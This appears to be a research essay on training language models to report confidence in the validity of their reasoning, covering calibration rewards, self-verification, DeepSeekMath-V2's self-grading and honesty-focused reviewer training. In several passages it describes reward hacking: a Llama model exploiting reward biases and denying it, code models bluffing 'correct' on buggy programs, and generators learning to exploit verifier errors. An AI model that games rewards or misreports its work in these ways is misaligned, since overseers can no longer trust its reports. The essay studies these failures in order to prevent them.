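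The filter is fairly weak. In a sample of the model's solutions from before training, Claude judged that 26% of the solutions with right answers contained flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping half at random would have removed 50%.

Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers from the model trained with outcome rewards alone and in 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. If the samples from before and after training are comparable, most of the improvement came from outcome rewards, as expected from Wen and colleagues' argument. But Ye and colleagues may have used different problems before and after training, and they note that Claude's judgements are approximate.

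None of these methods trains a model to report on its reasoning. They make false positives rarer, which narrows the gap between the two confidences that a well-calibrated model should report. At a false-positive rate of 6%, a model that is certain its answers are right should still average 94% confidence in its reasoning. For the reasoning confidence to be useful, it also has to be lower for the solutions that are flawed.

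### Training confidence in the answer

Researchers have successfully trained models to report confidence in their answers. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*C* − (*q* − *C*)²

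At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward reaches its maximum, *p*², when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability as its confidence. Without the first *C* in the formula, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

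Damani and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary outcome-based training, and its accuracy was almost the same. The benefit carried over to six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia, where the average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training.

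*CALIBER* trains a model's confidence before and after reasoning on different targets. The target before reasoning is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target after reasoning is whether this particular answer is right. On subjects outside its training, a 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence during reasoning by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 4 when the answer was wrong.

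A model can therefore learn to report two different numbers in one response if each has its own target. But when the researchers used all the rewards from the start, the earlier confidence collapsed to a handful of values, so they had to train it alone for the first 400 of 500 training steps in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Even perfect training of this kind would never reward a model for accurately reporting its confidence in its reasoning. Of the 100 hypothetical solutions described at the start, 60 are valid, 15 are false positives and 25 have wrong answers. Given those answers, a model earns the highest possible RLCR reward by reporting 100% for all 75 right answers and 0% for the rest. If it noticed the flaw in a false positive solution and reported 20% instead, its reward for that solution would fall from 1 to 0.36. The training therefore encourages a model to notice flaws that lead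 to wrong answers, but not harmless ones.

The same problem affects training models to check their own solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right, but labelled each solution by its final answer alone. A model that struck out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would therefore earn a reward for approving its own solution.

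Within that limit, the training worked well. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge another model's solutions raised its accuracy at judging them from 45.6% to 62.3%. Training it to solve problems instead left that accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as one trained to solve them, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

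Chen and colleagues also had models continue unfinished reasoning that contained planted mistakes. The model trained to judge solutions reached the right answer more often than the others. This suggests that labels based on answers can help a model deal with some errors as it works. But the test measures success only by right answers, so it can't show whether the model would notice a flaw that doesn't change the answer.

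### A model that grades its own proofs

DeepSeek used the validity of the reasoning as a training target in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The company wanted its model to write rigorous proofs, which a model can't learn from rewards for final answers. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the model often claimed the proof was correct even though a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

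The researchers built the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematical experts graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list any issues it found in a proof and then grade it. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the experts' grade.

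A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the problems a verifier reports are real and justify its grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate.

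Finally, they trained a proof generator to write a proof, an analysis of that proof and a grade. If the response follows the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (quality of the self-analysis)

The accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus its difference from the verifier's grade. The table shows the reward when every accurate self-grade comes with a good analysis.

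| Proof | Self-grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.24 |
| Worthless | 1 | 0.00 |

For any proof, an honest grade gets a higher reward than a false one. But a worthless proof with an honest grade still gets a much lower reward than a sound proof, so the generator also has a strong incentive to fix the problems it finds before giving its final response.

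The formula rewards giving a verdict rather than a probability. Suppose the generator thinks its proof has a 70% chance of being sound and a 30% chance of being worthless. The expected accuracy of its self-grade would be 0.7 for a grade of 1, 0.5 for a grade of 0.5, and 0.3 for a grade of 0. If the quality of the analysis is the same in each case, the generator should claim that the proof is sound. A grade of 1 would still be best if it could choose any number between 0 and 1. With a squared penalty like the one in RLCR, it would instead do best by reporting 0.7.

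The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts judged the proofs. These results took a lot of computation, since the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

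The evidence that the model grades itself honestly is less independent. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, the model produced 32 proofs for each and graded them itself. DeepSeek's own verifier judged the proofs the model rated best to be much better than average. DeepSeek also reports that when the model failed to solve a competition problem fully, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. The paper doesn't report how often the model gave full marks to proofs that experts rejected.

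A generator rewarded for agreeing with a verifier might also learn to predict the verifier's mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a reward based only on behaviour can't directly reward a model for saying what it believes. If the reward tracks the truth, the model still does best by reporting what it thinks is most likely true, and this may hold even if the evaluator makes random mistakes. But a model that learns what causes the evaluator's mistakes can gain by exploiting them. DeepSeek's generator started as a copy of the verifier, so the two could easily miss the same errors.

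DeepSeek's training problems gave the model a statement to prove, so usually only the validity of the proof was in doubt. The prompt also allows for problems that ask for an answer, but the model then gives the whole solution a single grade, so a right answer with a badly flawed proof and a wrong answer could both get 0. DeepSeek's work therefore shows that developers can use validity as a training target, but not that a model can estimate validity separately from whether the answer is right.

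A developer could try to train both kinds of confidence by extending RLCR. The model would also report *r*, its confidence in its reasoning, and *V* would be 1 if the reasoning was valid and 0 if it was flawed. Adding *V* − (*r* − *V*)² to the reward would encourage the model to report *r* accurately. The first *V* serves the same purpose as the first *C* in the original formula. Without it, the model could earn a perfect score on this part by writing obvious nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. The method would need reliable labels for the reasoning behind right answers, which are much harder to obtain than an answer key.

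### Rewarding honest reports

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work in which OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" about their own conduct after the main answer. The reward for honesty was independent of how well the model did the task. According to this summary, the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. An unnoticed mistake in a derivation isn't misbehaviour, though, so a model that confesses reliably might still fail to report one.

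Dietz and colleagues go further by training a reviewer that can't affect the answer. The reviewer is a small set of extra parameters that they add to a model and switch on only after it has responded. They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The reviewer caught 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model reading the same responses caught only 46.1% of the exploiting ones, so the reviewer probably used knowledge that wasn't visible in the text.

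This kind of training seems to transfer between subjects. A version of the reviewer trained without examples of exploiting rewards did almost as well. Dietz and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit hidden objectives. The experiments described above on rewarding valid reasoning all used mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that learns to grade proofs would also judge a legal or medical argument well.

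Work on logic and computer code shows how a badly chosen reward can make a model's reports worse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a program is correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, and a checker would test that input. It could also answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward with no check. A model could therefore earn that reward by answering "correct" for a buggy program.

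One of their code models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If the reward for a valid input is 1, an attempt has an average reward of 0.735, so a reward of 0.8 for answering "correct" favors bluffing. In the experiments, honesty had never collapsed by the end of training when an attempt initially had a higher average reward than a bluff. When it had a lower one, the models usually learned to bluff, although some avoided this by getting better at finding failing inputs during training.

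Rewarding models too heavily for finding faults caused the opposite problem. When an attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A reward for finding flaws in reasoning could similarly teach a model to doubt sound arguments.

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In one version of this task, some models learned to claim that statements followed when they didn't. A linear probe trained on the model's activations before the reinforcement learning could still identify which statements followed. Similarly, a model that learned to always call its reasoning sound might retain information about the flaws that its stated confidence no longer reflected.
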